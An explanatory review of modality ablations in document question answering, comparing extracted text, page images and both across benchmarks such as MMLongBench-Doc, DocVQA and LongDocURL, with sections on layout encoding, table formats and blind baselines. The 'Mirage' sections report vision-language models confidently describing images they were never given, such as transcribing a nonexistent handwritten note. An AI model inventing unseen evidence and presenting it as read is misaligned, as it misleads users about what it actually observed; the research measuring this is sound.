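# Modality ablations in document question answering: what changes when a model gets images, extracted text or whole pages

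## How a document reaches a model, and how an input is tested by removing it

Document question answering (document QA) is the task of answering a question from a supplied document, such as a PDF report, a form, a slide deck or a scientific paper. These documents mix prose with tables, charts and photographs, and their layout often carries meaning too. Vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and write text, now handle much of this work. Anyone building a system around a VLM has to choose whether to send it the document's extracted text, an image of each page, or both. A modality ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one of these kinds of input and measures the effect on the answers. Engineers run ablations because page images usually cost more than text, and researchers also use them to find out what a model relies on, although that is harder to determine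 from an ablation than it seems.

An item in a document QA test set consists of a question, a document and a reference answer. Annotators usually also mark the gold pages, which contain the evidence, and the evidence type (running text, table, layout, chart or figure). *MMLONGBENCH-DOC* (Ma, Zang and colleagues, 2024) gives three examples about the Tsinghua University campus. The first question is what a patient should do after registering at the campus hospital, and the answer is in an image on page 22. The second is which coffee shop is nearest to point J on the campus map, and answering it takes an image and a table on pages 18 and 30. The third is what the main colour of the campus bicycle is. The document doesn't give the colour, so the model should decline to answer, which is called abstention.

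### From PDF to model input

A PDF exported from a word processor has a text layer, which holds the exact characters of the text and their positions on the page. A library such as PyMuPDF can extract these characters without misreading any, but the output is a plain string. Suppose a table has the columns Region, 2022 and 2023, and the row for the south is empty under 2022 and has an 11 under 2023. Plain extraction can turn that row into "South 11", which doesn't show which year the 11 belongs to. Text in two columns may come out in the wrong order. Plain extraction also drops photographs and anything a chart shows through height, slope or colour, though the numbers printed on the bars often survive because the charting program wrote them into the PDF as characters.

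A scan is a picture of a page and has no text layer. Optical character recognition (OCR) software turns pictures of text into characters, but it makes mistakes. In *Text, Pixels, or Both?*, Pottanigari, Kharaghani and colleagues (2026) compared five OCR systems by recall, the share of a page's words that the software recovers, in any order. On a set of receipts, the widely used open-source program Tesseract recovered 47% of the words, and the in-house engine of ServiceNow, the company behind the study, recovered 88%. On noisy scanned forms, the figures were 59% and 82%. A system can score high on this measure and still scramble a table. Researchers sometimes run OCR on digital PDFs too, as Ma and colleagues did with Tesseract, so the quality of "text-only input" can differ considerably between experiments.

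A layout-aware parser extracts text and also records structure such as headings and table cells. MinerU, an open-source parser, can write a table as HTML. Docmind, a service from Alibaba, writes it in Markdown, a plain-text notation that separates cells with vertical bars. Both formats keep the empty cell in the southern row and the 11 under 2023. But the parser has to infer the structure from the positions of the characters, and its output doesn't show the model where it has inferred wrongly. The text still leaves out colours, arrows and photographs.

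Page-image input skips text extraction. Software renders each page as a picture at a chosen resolution. Ma and colleagues used 144 dots per inch, which makes a US letter page about 1,224 by 1,584 pixels, while Pottanigari and colleagues used 300. The model divides the picture into small patches, and an encoder turns these into image tokens, lists of numbers that the language model processes alongside the tokens of the question. In principle the picture keeps everything on the page, but it can take hundreds or even thousands of image tokens, a problem that *Sculpting the Vector Space* (Yan, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes for systems that search documents by page image. To reduce the number, engineers shrink the pages or paste several into one picture. Most of the open-source models in Ma and colleagues' tests received an entire document packed into one or five images. Small print blurs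 at that size, and the model has only the pixels to read it from.

Combined input sends extracted text together with the page images. Some services do this with any uploaded PDF. Ak, Mohta and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA*, report that the programming interface for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's model, converts each page of a PDF into a rendered image plus its text layer. On MMLongBench-Doc, the benchmark that Ma and colleagues built, this took an average of 80,000 input tokens per question, against 32,000 for page images alone and 21,000 for plain extracted text. (The images-only runs also capped the size of each page, which accounts for part of the difference.)

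### Two benchmarks and their scoring

Most experiments that compare these inputs on long PDFs use MMLongBench-Doc, LongDocURL or both. Ten members of Ma and colleagues' team, all PhD holders or PhD students, wrote and revised the questions for MMLongBench-Doc. The team then gave GPT-4o each question without the accompanying document and removed the 94 it answered correctly. In the first tests, GPT-4o reached 42.8% accuracy when given page images. The best score on the benchmark's online leaderboard is now 61.9%.

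Deng, Yuan and colleagues (2024) built *LongDocURL* from 396 PDFs of 50 to 150 pages each, selected from 200,000 PDFs in a web crawl. Models such as GPT-4o drafted the questions from the output of PDF parsers, and human annotators then checked them against the original pages. Drafting from parsed text may have favoured questions that extracted text can answer. The model has to look up facts, calculate with them, and locate things, for instance by naming the section that matches a given description.

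| | MMLongBench-Doc | LongDocURL |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 135 | 396 |
| Average pages per document | 47.5 | 85.6 |
| Questions | 1,082 at release | 2,325 |
| Unanswerable questions | 223 at release | 2 |
| Questions with evidence on several pages | 365 | 1,230 |
| Questions by evidence type (some have several) | text 305, layout 119, table 218, chart 178, image 304 | text 994, layout 779, table 556, figure (including charts) 871 |

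MMLongBench-Doc exists in several versions, so percentages from different papers are not always based on the same set of questions. A later release has 1,091 questions, 244 of them unanswerable. *TAEC* (2026), a paper on retrieving pages for visual questions, gives its main results on only the other 847, because its method was not designed to help a model decline to answer. Zhang (2026), in *MMLongBench-Doc-V2*, corrected 106 of the original 1,082 annotations and dropped eleven questions, leaving 1,071. Zhang found the errors by auditing questions that one capable system had answered confidently but received no credit for, so the 106 corrections can't be used to estimate the overall error rate. A wrong reference answer lowers the score when a model answers correctly but makes no difference when the model would have failed anyway, so these errors tend to shrink the gap between a good input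 and a poor one in an ablation.

Scoring methods can also make results differ. In the official procedure for both benchmarks, GPT-4o extracts a short answer from the model's response, and fixed rules compare it with the reference. These rules can reject a correct answer because of its format. Zhang's examples include mismatches between 1358000 and 1,358,000, and between "-60.3%" and "60.3% decrease". Many researchers therefore use a second language model as a judge, which receives the question, reference answer and response and decides whether the response is correct. Zhang's judge never sees the document, so it cannot misread the document, and it accepts only a clean refusal on unanswerable questions.

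It is unclear how much the choice of scorer matters. In *SimpleDoc*, Jain, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe a system that searches a document for relevant pages before answering, and report 72.3% on LongDocURL with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Ak and colleagues ran the same system under the official rules, got 63.4%, and attributed the difference to lenient judging. But they used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to read the pages, while Jain and colleagues had used models from Alibaba's Qwen family, so the scorer was not the only thing that changed. On MMLongBench-Doc, the two runs scored nearly the same, at 60.8% and 60.6%.

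### Four conditions and the gaps between them

An ablation that gives or withholds text and page images has four basic conditions: no document, text only, page images only, and both. Jain and colleagues ran all four in a pilot for SimpleDoc, using the open-weight model Qwen2.5-VL-32B on a 1,073-question version of MMLongBench-Doc. They supplied only the gold pages, so finding the right pages was not part of the test. The model scored 22.18% with no pages, 42.40% with text extracted from the gold pages by PDF tools, 67.94% with images of those pages, and 69.06% with both.

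| Comparison | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Text added to nothing | +20.22 |
| Text added to page images | +1.12 |
| Page images added to nothing | +45.76 |
| Page images added to text | +26.66 |
| Page images in place of text | +25.54 |

Extracted text adds 20.2 points for a model with no other input from the document and 1.1 points for a model that already has the page images. Both are correct measurements of the effect of text. They differ because a model that can read the page images already has most of what the extracted text would give it. The remaining 1.1 points may come from words too small or blurred for the model to read, or from digits it would otherwise misread. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages each input's effect over the two orders in which the inputs can be added. It credits text with 10.7 points and images with 36.2, which sum to the whole gain of 46.9,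 but adding or removing text in this experiment never changes the score by 10.7 points.

The 25.5-point gap between images and text combines missing visual evidence, such as charts and photographs, with damage to textual evidence. Text extraction loses the page layout and may garble tables. Pottanigari and colleagues raise the same caveat about their own comparison, and add that the models may process the two inputs differently.

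In the preprint, the caption of the table with the pilot's four scores still includes the words "values to be filled", apparently left over from drafting. The scores do not look like placeholders, because each corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 1,073 (238, 455, 729 and 741), and those for no page and for gold images appear again in the main results. In the same main results, the model with gold-page images scored 30.80% on LongDocURL, far below the 72.30% of the full SimpleDoc system. Jain and colleagues do not explain this result, which conflicts with their view of gold pages as an upper bound. The MMLongBench-Doc figures show no such contradiction, but they come from a single model. Adding text to images produced 12 more correct answers, a gain that Jain and colleagues call not significant without reporting a test.

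The model scored 22.18% on MMLongBench-Doc with no page at all. Unanswerable questions make up 22.4% of the later release (244 of 1,091) and 20.6% of the original set, so a model that declined every question would score about the same. Because a model without a document has good reason to decline, most of the score probably came from refusals, but Jain and colleagues do not split the no-page score by question type, so this is unconfirmed. One of their other results is evidence against it, since the same model without pages scored 19.78% on LongDocURL, where only two questions are unanswerable. Some LongDocURL questions list options to choose from, and others may have answers that a model can guess or already know. Ma and colleagues removed from MMLongBench-Doc the questions that GPT-4o could answer without the document, which makes correct guesses rarer there, though still possible for a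 different model.

Refusals complicate the other conditions too. An unanswerable question has no gold page, and Jain and colleagues do not state what the model received in its place. In the gold-image run, the model got 77.53% of these questions right, which contributes about 16 or 17 points to its overall score of 67.94. If the whole no-page score came from refusals, the score on answerable questions rose from almost nothing to roughly 65%, a larger gain than the gap between the two overall scores. Ma and colleagues avoided this problem in their gold-page runs by using only answerable questions.

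### Comparing the same questions in pairs

Total scores don't show which questions a model got right. Because every condition uses the same questions, researchers can compare the answers question by question. The informative cases are the discordant questions, which the model answers correctly under one input and wrongly under the other. Here are two invented experiments with 200 questions each.

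| | Experiment A | Experiment B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with both inputs | 90 | 116 |
| Correct with images only | 40 | 14 |
| Correct with text only | 28 | 2 |
| Wrong with both inputs | 42 | 68 |
| Accuracy with images | 65% | 65% |
| Accuracy with text | 59% | 59% |

In both experiments, the model scores six points higher with images than with text. In B, it answers nearly the same questions correctly with either input, plus a few more with images. In A, the questions it answers correctly differ substantially between the two inputs. Switching from text to images gains 40 correct answers and loses 28. Choosing the better input for each question would raise accuracy to 79% in A but only 66% in B.

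Let *b* be the number of questions a model answers correctly only with images, *c* the number it answers correctly only with text, and *N* the total number of questions. The net gap is (*b* − *c*)/*N*, and the share of discordant questions is (*b* + *c*)/*N*. Readers can work out *b* and *c* if a paper publishes both figures, but not from the net gap alone. For example, the 12 extra correct answers in the SimpleDoc pilot could be 12 gains and no losses, or 60 gains and 48 losses.

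Pairing also matters for deciding whether a gap is more than chance. If two inputs were equally good, each discordant question would be equally likely to favor either one. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, gives the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one. That probability is about 0.004 for the split of 14 against 2 in B and about 0.18 for the split of 40 against 28 in A, so the same six-point gap is good evidence of a difference in B and weak evidence in A.

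Real experiments can look like A. Pottanigari and colleagues tested four commercial models on two document collections, with gold pages and with whole documents. In every combination, exactly one of text and images gave a correct answer on 19–25% of the questions. They ran each prediction five times and had GPT-5.2 judge it three times. The small ± values they report measure how much the models and the judge vary from run to run, not how much the result depends on the particular questions. They acknowledge that paired significance tests would have made the comparison sharper.

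### Need, sufficiency and use

Suppose a company report contains a bar chart of yearly sales. The bar for 2023 is labeled "4.2 million", and the caption reads "Sales reached 4.2 million units in 2023". A model asked how many units the company sold in 2023 can take the number from either the chart or the caption, so accuracy falls only when both are removed.

If a model gives the same answer when either the chart or the caption is removed, it does not need one when it has the other. This does not show that it ignores both, because it must have got the number from somewhere, and the experiment cannot tell where. Removing an input measures need, which is whether the answer depends on that input given everything that remains. Supplying an input by itself measures whether it is sufficient. Reliance is the degree to which an answer depends on an input when that input is present. Measuring it requires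 leaving both sources in place and altering one, for example by changing the caption to 3.9 million and seeing which number the model returns.

A fall in accuracy can also mislead. If a question mentions "the chart" and the chart has been removed, a model may decline to answer even though the caption contains the answer. The drop then reflects how the model handles a missing reference, not a lack of information.

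Redundancy of this kind is common in the benchmarks. Zhang had a language model mark the MMLongBench-Doc questions that require something plain text extraction cannot carry, such as colour, shape or the content of a photograph, and compared the marks with the evidence types that the original annotators had recorded. The model marked 314 questions. The annotators had tied 239 of these to a chart or figure, but not the other 75, which include questions such as how many bar charts a report contains. Another 231 chart or figure questions, about half of that group, were answerable from the text layer alone, usually because the number needed was printed as a label on the chart. The marks come from one pass by one model and no person has verified them, so the exact share is uncertain. Still, withholding the page images should reduce a model's accuracy on those 231 questions little or not at all,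 even if the model takes every answer from the chart whenever it can see one.

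## Early document benchmarks: keeping the words and dropping their position

*DocVQA* (Mathew, Karatzas and Jawahar, 2020) is a test set of 50,000 questions about 12,767 page images from an archive of industry documents, most of them from 1960 to 2000. The researchers told the question writers to copy each answer word for word from the page, so few answers could be found only in a photograph or the slope of a line.

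The main score is ANLS (average normalized Levenshtein similarity), which gives partial credit to answers with small OCR errors. Each answer's score is 1 minus the fewest single-character edits needed to turn it into the reference, divided by the length of the longer string. If the edits amount to half that length or more, the answer scores 0. Human volunteers averaged 0.981 and matched a reference answer exactly on 94.36% of the questions.

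Mathew, Karatzas and Jawahar tested two families of model. LoRRA and M4C were developed for photographs that contain text, such as street signs. They combine OCR words with features from an object detector, which are lists of numbers describing the things it finds in a picture. The other family used BERT, Google's 2018 language model, and had no access to the image. The researchers joined the OCR words into one string, from top left to bottom right, and BERT marked where the answer began and ended.

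| Model on DocVQA's test questions | ANLS | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| LoRRA | 0.112 | 7.63% |
| LoRRA without object features | 0.100 | 6.43% |
| M4C, up to 50 words per page | 0.306 | 18.75% |
| M4C without object features, 50 words | 0.310 | 18.92% |
| M4C without object features, 500 words | 0.391 | 24.81% |
| BERT (large), trained on SQuAD and DocVQA | 0.665 | 55.77% |
| Human volunteers | 0.981 | 94.36% |

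Removing the object features lowered LoRRA's score by about one point (0.01 ANLS) and left M4C's unchanged. BERT, which received only the text string, beat both by a wide margin. That margin doesn't measure how much images help, because the models differ in many other ways. BERT had been trained on SQuAD, a large set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The original M4C read only 50 words, while the average DocVQA page has 183. Without object features, M4C still received the position and appearance of each word, so the ablation removed only part of its visual input.

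One question asks for the underlined heading just above a table. M4C answered correctly ("indications for implantation"), but BERT answered "total aneurism", two words that are next to each other in the OCR string. The answer appears intact somewhere in the OCR string for 77% of the test questions, but BERT scored only 55.77%, so it missed many answers that were present.

*InfographicVQA* (Mathew, Bagal and colleagues, 2021) has 30,035 questions about 5,485 infographics, a harder kind of page. Volunteers again scored close to perfect, at 0.980 ANLS. The best model scored 0.272. It was a LayoutLM, a descendant of BERT that also receives the position of each word, and it used no image features. Adding a feature for the whole picture, from a detector trained on document layouts, lowered the test score to 0.261, though it raised the validation score slightly. With a feature from a detector trained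 on photographs, the test score was 0.235, and attaching that feature to every word lowered it to 0.106.

The ablation tested only the visual features that the detectors extracted, so it doesn't show that the graphics are unnecessary. The detector trained on photographs found an average of 7 objects in an infographic, against 29 in an ordinary photograph, and the layout detector found 3, often including a box around the entire picture. Mathew, Bagal and colleagues concluded that these features carried little information. People's scores show that the pictures contained much more useful information than the features captured.

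*Capability-Routed Visual Retrieval and Evidence Threading for Long-Context Document Question Answering* (2026) reprints the DocVQA baselines under the label "historical floor only".

### One string, two forms

Consider a patient form with one line: the word "Insured", then the options "Yes" and "No", and a typed X beside one of them. On the first form the X stands just to the right of "Yes". On the second it stands just to the left of "No". Extracted as a flat string, both lines read "Insured Yes X No". The question "Is the patient insured?" has opposite answers on the two forms, and no model can tell from the string which form it has. Every character is correct. What flattening lost is the size of the gaps:

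```
Form 1:  Insured             Yes X        No
Form 2:  Insured             Yes        X No
```

Researchers have restored word positions either by giving the model the coordinates of each word or by keeping the gaps in the text.

### Adding each word's coordinates

Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *LayoutLM*, took BERT and added coordinates to its input. The procedure has four steps.

1. OCR software returns every word on the page together with its bounding box, meaning the positions of the left, top, right and bottom edges.
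2. The coordinates are rescaled to run from 0 to 1,000, whatever the size of the page.
3. The model looks up a learned vector for each of the four numbers. The left and right edges share one lookup table, and the top and bottom edges share another.
4. It adds these four vectors to the vector for the word itself and the vector for the word's place in the reading order.

From there on, the model works as BERT does. If the patient form is 1,000 pixels wide, the left edge of the X might be at 340 on the first form and at 410 on the second, so the model's input now differs between the two. To teach the model what positions mean, Xu, Li and colleagues hid some of the words on millions of scanned pages, kept their coordinates, and trained the model to guess them.

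Xu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *LayoutLMv2*, added the distances between words. A Transformer, the type of network behind all these models, computes an attention score for each pair of words, which sets how much one contributes to the representation of the other. LayoutLMv2 adjusts that score:

α′ = α + b(difference in reading order) + b(horizontal distance) + b(vertical distance)

Here α is the ordinary attention score, and each b is a learned number taken from its own set of values. On the first form, the left edge of the X is 40 units from the left edge of "Yes" and 90 from that of "No". On the second form, the distances are 110 and 20.

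Xu, Li and colleagues compared the original LayoutLM with plain BERT on three tasks, none of them question answering. In FUNSD, the model labels the words on scanned forms as questions, answers or headers. In SROIE, it extracts the company, date, address and total from receipts. Both tasks use the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. In RVL-CDIP, the model sorts pages into 16 types, such as email and invoice.

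| Input (base-size models) | Forms (F1) | Receipts (F1) | Page type (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only (BERT) | 0.603 | 0.910 | 89.81% |
| Words and coordinates | 0.787 | 0.944 | 91.78% |
| Words, coordinates and image features | 0.793 | 0.947 | 94.42% |

Adding coordinates appears to raise the score on forms by 18 points, and adding images by less than one. But LayoutLM had also trained on 11 million scanned pages that BERT never saw. After one pass over 500,000 pages, LayoutLM scored only 0.631 on forms, less than three points above BERT. This could mean that much of the 18-point gain came from training on business documents, or that a model needs many pages to learn what coordinates mean. The comparison doesn't include a BERT trained on the same 11 million pages without coordinates, which would be needed to separate the two explanations.

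A later experiment comes closer to that control. *Visually Guided Generative Text-Layout Pre-training for Document Intelligence* (2024) describes a model that learns to write out a page's words and their locations. Removing the location part of this training lowered F1 from 87.61 to 81.42 on the same forms and from 95.59 to 91.54 on a set of receipts. The six-point drop on the forms is much smaller than the earlier 18-point drop, but the models are too different to compare the two directly. *DocLLM* (2024) likewise found that, in small training runs of a generative language model, the version whose attention used only text was the worst at predicting the next word of unseen documents.

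The cleanest early ablation of image features is in *LayoutLMv3* (Huang, Lv and colleagues, 2022), which compares a version trained on words and coordinates with one that also received the page image, cut into patches. Both versions had the same size and number of training steps. With the image, F1 rose from 88.64 to 89.78 on forms and from 96.27 to 96.49 on receipts, and accuracy in classifying page types rose from 95.33% to 95.53%. These small gains needed extra training objectives that made the model predict hidden patches and match words to patches. Without those objectives, adding the patches slightly lowered the scores on receipts and page types.

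Image features improved accuracy in classifying page types by 2.6 points in LayoutLM but only 0.2 in LayoutLMv3. They had less to add in LayoutLMv3 because its version without images already beat the full LayoutLM. Low resolution also helps explain the small gain. LayoutLMv3 shrinks each page to 224 by 224 pixels, which makes ten-point type on a letter page about three pixels high, too small to read. The image could still show where blocks of text and pictures lay, but the coordinates mostly gave that already. This ablation therefore has little bearing on models that receive pages at a legible resolution.

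Huang and colleagues did not run the ablation on DocVQA. Their full base-size model scored 78.76 there (ANLS times 100), against 66.42 for RoBERTa, a text-only relative of BERT. The 12-point gap combines the effects of coordinates, images and training on scanned pages.

### Keeping the gaps in plain text

Using coordinates requires a model built to take them as input, but the strongest language models in 2023 were closed commercial products that took plain text. In *Layout and Task Aware Instruction Prompt for Zero-shot Document Image Question Answering*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to convey layout with spaces and line breaks instead. Their method, LATIN-Prompt, sorts the OCR segments into rows from top to bottom and from left to right. It calculates the width of one character by dividing the width of the row with the most characters by its character count. It then fills the gap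 between neighbouring segments in a row with the number of spaces that fit at that width, and ends each row with a line break.

Suppose a character on the patient form is 10 pixels wide. On the first form, the 10-pixel gap between "Yes" and the X becomes one space, and the 80-pixel gap between the X and "No" becomes eight. This produces the first line of the printed example above, and the same conversion on the second form produces the other line.

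Wang and colleagues reported that LATIN-Prompt raised Claude's DocVQA score by 263%, from 0.230 to 0.834. Most of the gain comes from the prompt's instructions to answer briefly in the document's own words, rather than from layout. Without these instructions, Claude in 2023 tended to reply in full sentences, and a full sentence around a two-word answer scores 0 under ANLS. An ablation on DocVQA's validation questions measures the effects of layout and instructions separately, for both Claude and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5).

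| Prompt | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Flat text, no instructions | 0.214 | 0.680 |
| Spaced text, no instructions | 0.364 | 0.756 |
| Flat text with instructions | 0.783 | 0.749 |
| Spaced text with instructions | 0.831 | 0.814 |

With the instructions in place, adding spacing raises the score by 4.9 points for Claude and 6.4 for ChatGPT. On InfographicVQA the gains are 5.8 and 3.7. These are the best early measurements of how much position helps in question answering, because only the whitespace changes while the model, words and instructions stay the same.

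In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the question is how many persons were present at a committee meeting on 5 April 2012. When the table was flattened, the row ended in "6 4" under a garbled header, and Claude answered 4. With the spacing restored, it answered 6, which is correct.

On the test questions, Claude with spaced text scored 0.8336 without any training on DocVQA. The large LayoutLMv3, which was trained on DocVQA and received coordinates and images, scored 0.8337. Well-spaced text was therefore sufficient for most DocVQA questions. OpenAI reported a score of 0.884 for GPT-4, but GPT-4 is a different model that could also take images, so the five-point gain can't be attributed to image input. Smaller models benefited less from the spacing. Alpaca, an open model with 7 billion parameters, went from 0.357 to 0.420 with the full LATIN-Prompt, which includes instructions as well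 as spacing.

### Tables as text and tables as pictures

Once models could accept images, researchers could give the same model a table as text or as an image. In *Tables as Texts or Images*, Deng, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested both forms with GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, using 100 examples from each of six datasets. The text version listed the column names and then the cells, row by row. The image version was a plain picture of the same table. Both versions came from clean structured data, so the comparison leaves out the errors a parser makes on a real PDF.

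In most cases the models did about equally well with pictures of tables and with text. Both models were significantly better with pictures on FinQA, which asks for calculations from financial reports, and significantly better with text on WikiTQ and TabFact, which use Wikipedia tables. Deng, Sun and colleagues suggest that pictures reduce the dense text a model has to process when the surrounding passage is long, and that the models' training data probably included the Wikipedia tables as text, but they tested neither explanation. Each dataset had only 100 examples, so the results that look about equal could hide differences of several points.

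Prompt wording also affected scores. With tables given as text and brackets around each row, Gemini Pro averaged 38.4% over four datasets with a plain prompt and 57.3% when asked to reason step by step. The main comparison of text with images used the plain prompt, so it greatly understated what Gemini could do.

Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues (2025) argued that earlier comparisons lacked controls, and in *Texts or Images?* they varied table size and question type separately. Text worked best for large tables. For small tables, text alone was enough to look up a cell, but text and image together worked best for questions that also required reasoning. They also found that multimodal models outperformed text-only language models when both received text. A study that gives images to a multimodal model and text to a text-only one therefore mixes the effect of the input with the effect of the model.

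The weakness with large tables fits other work from the same year. *Toward Real-World Table Agents* (2025), a survey, calls large tables the most significant problem for image input because existing methods struggle with the very high resolution these tables need. *Multimodal Tabular Reasoning with Privileged Structured Information* (2025) compared models with and without access to the structured table and traced the difficulty to a step before reasoning, when a model that has only the picture must work out which cells belong together.

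Text has its own weakness, because a table loses structure when software writes it out as a string. *Table as a Modality for Large Language Models* traces the errors of even advanced language models to this loss and proposes a separate encoder that passes the structure to the model directly. Zhou and colleagues' result for small tables is compatible with both complaints, since a model with both inputs can take the characters from the text and the arrangement from the picture. Their scores show that the combination helps, but not that models use the inputs this way.

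## Asking the question with the images or the document withheld

A blind baseline is the score a model gets from the question alone, without the image or document. Researchers use it to check how much of a model's accuracy could have come from other sources. If a model scores 70% with page images and 10% without them, it got most of its correct answers from the pages, but if it still scores 55% without them, the test is a poor measure of whether it can read the pages. Blind scores vary widely between test sets and depend on how researchers withhold the image or document and what they tell the model about it.

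### Descriptions of images that don't exist

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, studied how models respond to questions about an image they haven't been given. They assembled Phantom-0, a set of 200 such questions in 20 categories, including X-rays, circuit diagrams, handwritten notes and newspapers. They sent each question without telling the model that anything was missing. If a question could pass for general knowledge, such as what phase the moon is in, they added "Answer based on the image." GPT-5 then checked each reply for a mention of the missing image or any sign of uncertainty. The mirage rate is the percentage of replies with neither.

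The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, had an average mirage rate of more than 60%. Gemini 3 Pro "transcribed" a handwritten note that it had not been given as a reminder to check the expiration date of the milk. It also identified the language of a newspaper as Spanish and named two mastheads as evidence, but at a lower reasoning setting it answered Chinese. When Asadi and colleagues added an instruction to rely on the visual evidence, a common instruction in evaluations, the mirage rate of most models rose to 90–100%. The models noticed the missing image more often in the companies' chat products than through APIs, but a line stating that the message had one attachment raised the mirage rate again.

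The GPT-5 judge received only the replies, so it could count a confident answer as a mirage even if the answer described no image. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, later gave the same judging prompt to a different model and compared its verdicts with people's labels. The two agreed well on replies to blank images but much less well on replies to wrong images.

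### The mirage score

A model that invents an image can still choose the right answer. To measure how much accuracy survives, Asadi and colleagues define a ratio:

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images × 100%

They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, with and without the images. VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM cover radiology, microscopy and medical expertise. MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME cover academic subjects and video. None of the six tests document QA. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

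Asadi and colleagues also report that in every pairing of model and benchmark, the accuracy without images was larger than the accuracy the images added. Their own counts don't fully support this. Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 of 1,042 MicroVQA questions correctly without images (32.1%) and scored 68.8% with them, a larger gain of 36.7 points. On MedXpertQA-MM it scored 37.9% without images and 77.8% with them, a gain of 39.9 points. The counts may come from a separate run, but the paper doesn't explain the mismatch.

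The ratio also includes luck. Suppose a test has only four-option questions, so that picking at random gives 25%. Here are three invented models.

| | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with images | 36% | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy without images | 25% | 25% | 45% |
| Mirage score | 69% | 42% | 75% |
| Mirage score with chance subtracted | 0% | 0% | 57% |

Without images, P and Q can only guess, while R can work out answers from the question. The mirage score is a model's accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them. P scores 69%, close to R, because its accuracy with images is so low that guessing accounts for most of it. Subtracting the 25 points of chance from both accuracies before dividing separates R from P and Q.

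Subtracting chance also changes the real results. MMMU-Pro has four options per question in this experiment, and GPT-5.1 scored 47.9% without images and 76.0% with them. Its mirage score is 63%, or 45% with chance subtracted. All 430 VQA-RAD questions have a yes-or-no answer, so a model that scored 80% with images and guessed without them would get a mirage score of 63%. This may partly explain why medical benchmarks had the highest mirage scores. But luck doesn't explain the whole effect. The three models with published counts scored 45–50% on MMMU-Pro without images, nearly twice the chance rate, even though MMMU-Pro had been filtered to remove questions that text-only models could solve.

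### Sources of correct blind answers

A model can be right without the input in four ways. Take an invented test about a company's annual report.

- **Memory.** The model may already know who ran the company in 2019.
- **Wording.** If most questions that begin "Is there a" have the answer yes, the model can do well by always answering yes to them.
- **Answer options.** A random pick from four is right a quarter of the time, and a model can do better by ruling out implausible options.
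- **Credit for refusing.** If the report doesn't contain the answer, the scorer may count "not answerable" as correct, as probably happened with much of the 22% that SimpleDoc's model scored without any page.

Asking open-ended questions limits the help a model gets from answer options, and reporting unanswerable questions separately isolates the credit it gets for refusing to answer. Using recent or private documents makes the model's memory less useful. Cues in a question's wording are harder to remove because they can be unintentional.

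Asadi and colleagues showed how strong such cues can be using Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters. They trained it on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a set of four-option questions about chest X-rays, after removing the X-rays. On held-out test questions, it outscored every frontier multimodal model they compared it with and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. The base model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it had probably not seen the test questions. It must have learned which answers tend to go with which questions and options. This doesn't show that the larger models ignore the X-rays, because none of them got the same training.

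Ahmed and colleagues offer a mathematical account of why models pick up such habits. They measure what an image V contributes to an answer A, given the question Q, as conditional mutual information:

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the uncertainty about the answer after reading the question, and the second is the uncertainty that remains after also seeing the image. For a yes-or-no question with no clue in its wording, the first term is 1 bit. If the answer to questions worded this way is yes nine times out of ten, it falls to 0.47 bits. If the image always settles the answer, the second term is zero, so the image provides 1 bit of information in the first case and 0.47 in the second. Ahmed and colleagues prove that, under the standard training objective, the gap between the best possible model and the best model that ignores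 images is exactly the first term minus the second. Training on questions with predictable answers therefore puts little pressure on a model to use the image.

When a model answers correctly without the images, it can be difficult to tell whether it is using memorized data or clues in the question's wording. When Asadi and colleagues named the dataset in the prompt, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images rose on both MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. They suggest that models have learned the datasets' patterns from public training questions and from test questions that leaked into their training data.

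### Telling the model that the image is missing

Researchers commonly run a blind baseline either by leaving out the image without telling the model, or by telling the model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared the two using GPT-5.1 on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. Their guessing instruction also asked the model to give a reason. Accuracy was lower with this instruction on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, silent removal scored higher in 23 of the 30 subjects, the guessing instruction scored higher in five, and the two tied in two.

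Asadi and colleagues propose that GPT-5.1 answers differently when it treats the missing image as present, because it describes a plausible image and draws on associations that it doesn't use when it reasons only from the question. Ahmed and colleagues similarly propose that the model fills in the image most likely to accompany the question, then answers about that image. For example, given a question about an electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity, a model may fill in a trace showing a heart attack, because unremarkable traces are less likely to end up in a dataset. If the question writer chose such a trace too, the answer is correct. In 200 runs for each of five kinds of medical image, Gemini 3 Pro's invented diagnoses did lean towards disease, including heart attacks and melanoma.

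Neither group tested this explanation directly. The comparison covers one model, and the guessing instruction also asked for a written reason, so it changed two things at once. Still, benchmark designers who use the guessing version to filter out questions that models can answer without the image may miss many of them.

Removing images without telling the model also causes a problem, because some models notice and decline to answer. In *Science Edge Evaluation*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 28 models on 1,116 chemistry, biology and materials science questions about evidence such as spectra, gels and microscope images. The prompt asked for an analysis and a final answer. Removing the images lowered average accuracy from 35.5% to 21.0%. The 21.0% is notable because Han and colleagues had already removed or revised questions answerable from text alone. Models pointed out the missing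 image and withheld an answer in only 9.2% of replies. The rate was 0% for Claude Opus 5 and 51.2% for Grok 4.7.

Han and colleagues scored these refusals as wrong, so a model that declines more gets a lower blind score.

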